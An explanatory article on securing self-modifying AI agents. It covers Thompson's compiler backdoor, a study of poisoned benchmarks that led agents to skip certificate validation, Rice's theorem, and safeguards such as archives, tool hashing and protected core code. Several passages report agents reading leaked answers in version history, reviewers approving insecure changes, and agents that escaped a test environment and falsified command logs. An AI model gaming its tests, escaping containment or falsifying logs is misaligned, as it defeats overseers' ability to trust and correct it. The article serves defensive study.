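Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret way in. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can find this change. The attacker therefore adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it translates a compiler. The attacker can then delete both from the source code. An engineer who reads the clean source will find nothing wrong, but translating it with the altered compiler will produce another altered compiler.

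Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Few people could follow that advice, but his example shows why an inspector needs to know which tools built a program as well as what its source code contains. When an agent writes its own successor, the old agent is one of those tools, like the compiler in Thompson's example.

### Poisoned benchmarks

Roesner and Kohno tested whether an attacker could corrupt a self-modifying agent without altering its code or language model. Their hypothetical attacker controls only the benchmark, the set of tasks the agent uses to judge and improve itself. In their main experiment, these tasks favoured code that skips certificate validation, the check that a program has reached the genuine website. The researchers then gave the resulting agents ordinary tasks that offered no reason to skip this check.

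Roesner and Kohno studied the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a research system from 2025. Only the Darwin Gödel Machine needed a prompt change, because its diagnosis prompt asks for general improvements and discourages fixes for particular tasks. In early trials, the system never proposed the kind of tool the attack relied on, so they rewrote the prompt to encourage tools that supply reusable pieces of code. Their imagined attacker could not have made this change, so the results don't show that the attack works on the Darwin Gödel Machine as published.

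With that change, the Darwin Gödel Machine using the open model Qwen3.5-397B wrote insecure code in all 30 attempts at the ordinary tasks, in both runs. SICA did the same with Qwen3.5-397B and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and so did Hyperagents with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents that had improved themselves on a harmless version of the benchmark never wrote insecure code. The corrupted agents also skipped the check in at least 10 of every 15 attempts at larger tasks that included a minor web request, such as fetching a user's profile picture.

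Roesner and Kohno then removed the poisoned tasks and let one corrupted agent from each system keep improving itself on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 answers were insecure.

| System and model | At the start | After harmless tasks | After a general security benchmark | After tasks designed to undo the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine with the changed prompt, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
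| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The agents had no reason to drop the habit on the harmless tasks, because code that skips the check still works when the website is genuine. The general security benchmark included a task on this weakness, but it was worded differently from the ordinary tasks, and the agents could pass it without changing what they did elsewhere. The only benchmark that helped much was designed by people who already knew what the poison was. Even with that benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction, while SICA kept a milder version of it.

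Many attempts failed. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote an insecure tool in one of its two runs on the Darwin Gödel Machine, but never used it. The attack failed against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on that system but succeeded on the other two. A benchmark meant to plant a hidden backdoor mostly failed, and the researchers dropped several other kinds of weakness after early trials. An attack on a different check, which confirms that data has not been forged, worked less consistently. It produced insecure code in 43 of 48 attempts on the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 on Hyperagents and 15 on SICA.

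The study is good evidence that this kind of corruption can happen, but gives little idea of how likely it is in practice. The researchers ran each combination of system and model only once or twice, and every task in the benchmark was poisoned. They leave open whether a few bad tasks hidden in a large, trusted benchmark would have the same effect.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program can correctly determine, for every version of an agent that could be proposed, whether that version is safe. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has it.

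No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a customer's password. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program P eventually finishes. We would run the checker on a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when P finishes, so the checker's answer would tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

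The theorem applies just as much to programs that never change, although it is sometimes taken to mean that self-modifying systems are beyond verification. *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (Morse and Kozsik, 2026) restates the classical result that an ordinary program can simulate a self-modifying one by treating the changing code as data. Self-modification therefore doesn't let a computer calculate anything new, although the simulation may run more slowly.

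Rice's theorem leaves several kinds of assurance open:

- Someone can prove that a particular program has a particular property. Morse and Kozsik did this for a program that rewrites itself in order to detect tampering. They used proof-checking software to confirm a security theorem about their design, given stated assumptions about the computer it runs on.
- Designers can restrict what a system may become. If an agent can only switch 20 approved features on or off, the number of configurations is large but finite, and the theorem no longer stands in the way.
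- A system can check each change before installing it and reject any version that it cannot show to be acceptable. Such a checker will turn away some safe versions, but it doesn't have to give the right answer about every program.

Some useful checks don't require predicting behaviour. For example, a system can compare two files to confirm that a new version hasn't changed the permission rules. The practical obstacle to proving a large language model safe is usually that nobody has a precise definition of "safe" or a workable way to prove things about billions of weights.

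### When self-modification is easier to follow

A system that edits text and saves every version can be easier to understand than a model whose developers retrain it in private. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive shows, for example, that one agent replaced the command for overwriting a file with a command for changing one exact passage. A reader can find the agent it came from, compare their scores, remove the edit and rerun the tests. OpenAI had far more trouble explaining why GPT-4o began to flatter people.

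Roesner and Kohno's corrupted agents were also easier to inspect than Thompson's compiler, whose source code looked clean. The agents' bad instructions and tools were in plain text, and a security engineer who read them would probably have noticed that they switched off certificate validation.

A reviewer who can read an agent's instructions still can't always tell how the model will apply them. In the SICA run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent wrote an instruction to provide a way of disabling the check "when needed". A reviewer might have approved that, since companies sometimes have good reasons to disable the check on their own test servers. But the agent then disabled it in all 30 attempts at the ordinary tasks.

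An archive can also be too long to read. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce increasingly complicated code that people struggle to understand. The case for openness is therefore strongest when the edits are small, the archive is complete and someone has time to examine it. It is very weak when the system changes its weights, because people can learn little from a list of altered numbers.

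### Safeguards

An archive lets the operator return to an earlier version. This looks more reliable than trying to train a fault away, which worked badly for the poisoned agents. It only works if the operator knows roughly when the fault appeared and the agent cannot alter the archive. Full copies of a large model's weights take far more storage than text, although small LoRA updates like those SEAL uses take much less than full copies.

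Evaluators need protection from the agent they evaluate, because it could raise its score by making the test easier. The Darwin Gödel Machine prevents one version of this by keeping its selection rules fixed. But a fixed test can still be a bad one, as the poisoned benchmarks were. Roesner and Kohno also found that two of the systems had accidentally left the answers to some tasks in the project's version history, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked them up. The researchers suggest supplementing any outside benchmark with an internal one that rewards properties the agent must keep, such as security.

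Automated reviewers can miss the same problems as the agent. SICA's committee of three AI reviewers approved the insecure instructions. In one run, SICA labelled the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a safer rule, but the committee only asked for simpler wording. When the researchers added a reviewer told to block security problems, that reviewer approved the insecure change in the first round and rejected it in the next. Automated review would be more useful if a security objection blocked the change regardless of the benchmark score and a person examined disputed cases.

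Hashing an agent's tools also helps against the "rug-pull" attacks that Gertler and colleagues describe, in which a tool changes after someone has approved it but keeps its permissions. The harness can record the tool's hash at approval, check it before each use, and stop to ask for approval again if the hash has changed. An agent that often rewrites its own tools would trigger frequent requests, and people may start approving them without looking. The hash also doesn't cover code that a tool runs on someone else's server.

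Protecting core code is probably the most important of these measures, because the others depend on it. The agent should not be able to edit its permission rules, its isolated environment, its evaluator or its logs. The operating system or a separate machine has to enforce this limit, because a written instruction is only guidance to the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest including a part that can halt the rest of the system and that the system cannot modify. According to Gertler and colleagues, Claude Code's permission rules and isolation settings can be changed under the user's or organisation's authority, so the strength of the protection depends on how each customer sets it up.

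They propose that every product come with a list of which parts may change, which may not, and what enforces the difference. For each important change, a log should record the old and new values, who or what requested it, who authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it. A regulator could also use this list to approve some kinds of change in advance.

These measures work less well for systems that learn by changing their weights. In an essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, but it is not clear how to measure this drift, since even a small change to the weights can remove safety training. The Initiative also proposes keeping safety behaviour in a stable part of the model and letting only another part learn. It acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed.

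Logs can be wrong even when the agent cannot edit them. After OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, an independent investigation found that agents had shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones that ran. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained such false entries, all small in scale. Some agents also tried to alter earlier entries, but the investigators did not establish that any succeeded. Gertler and colleagues therefore recommend recording each change at the point where it takes effect, and regularly comparing the log with the configuration that a separate system observes.
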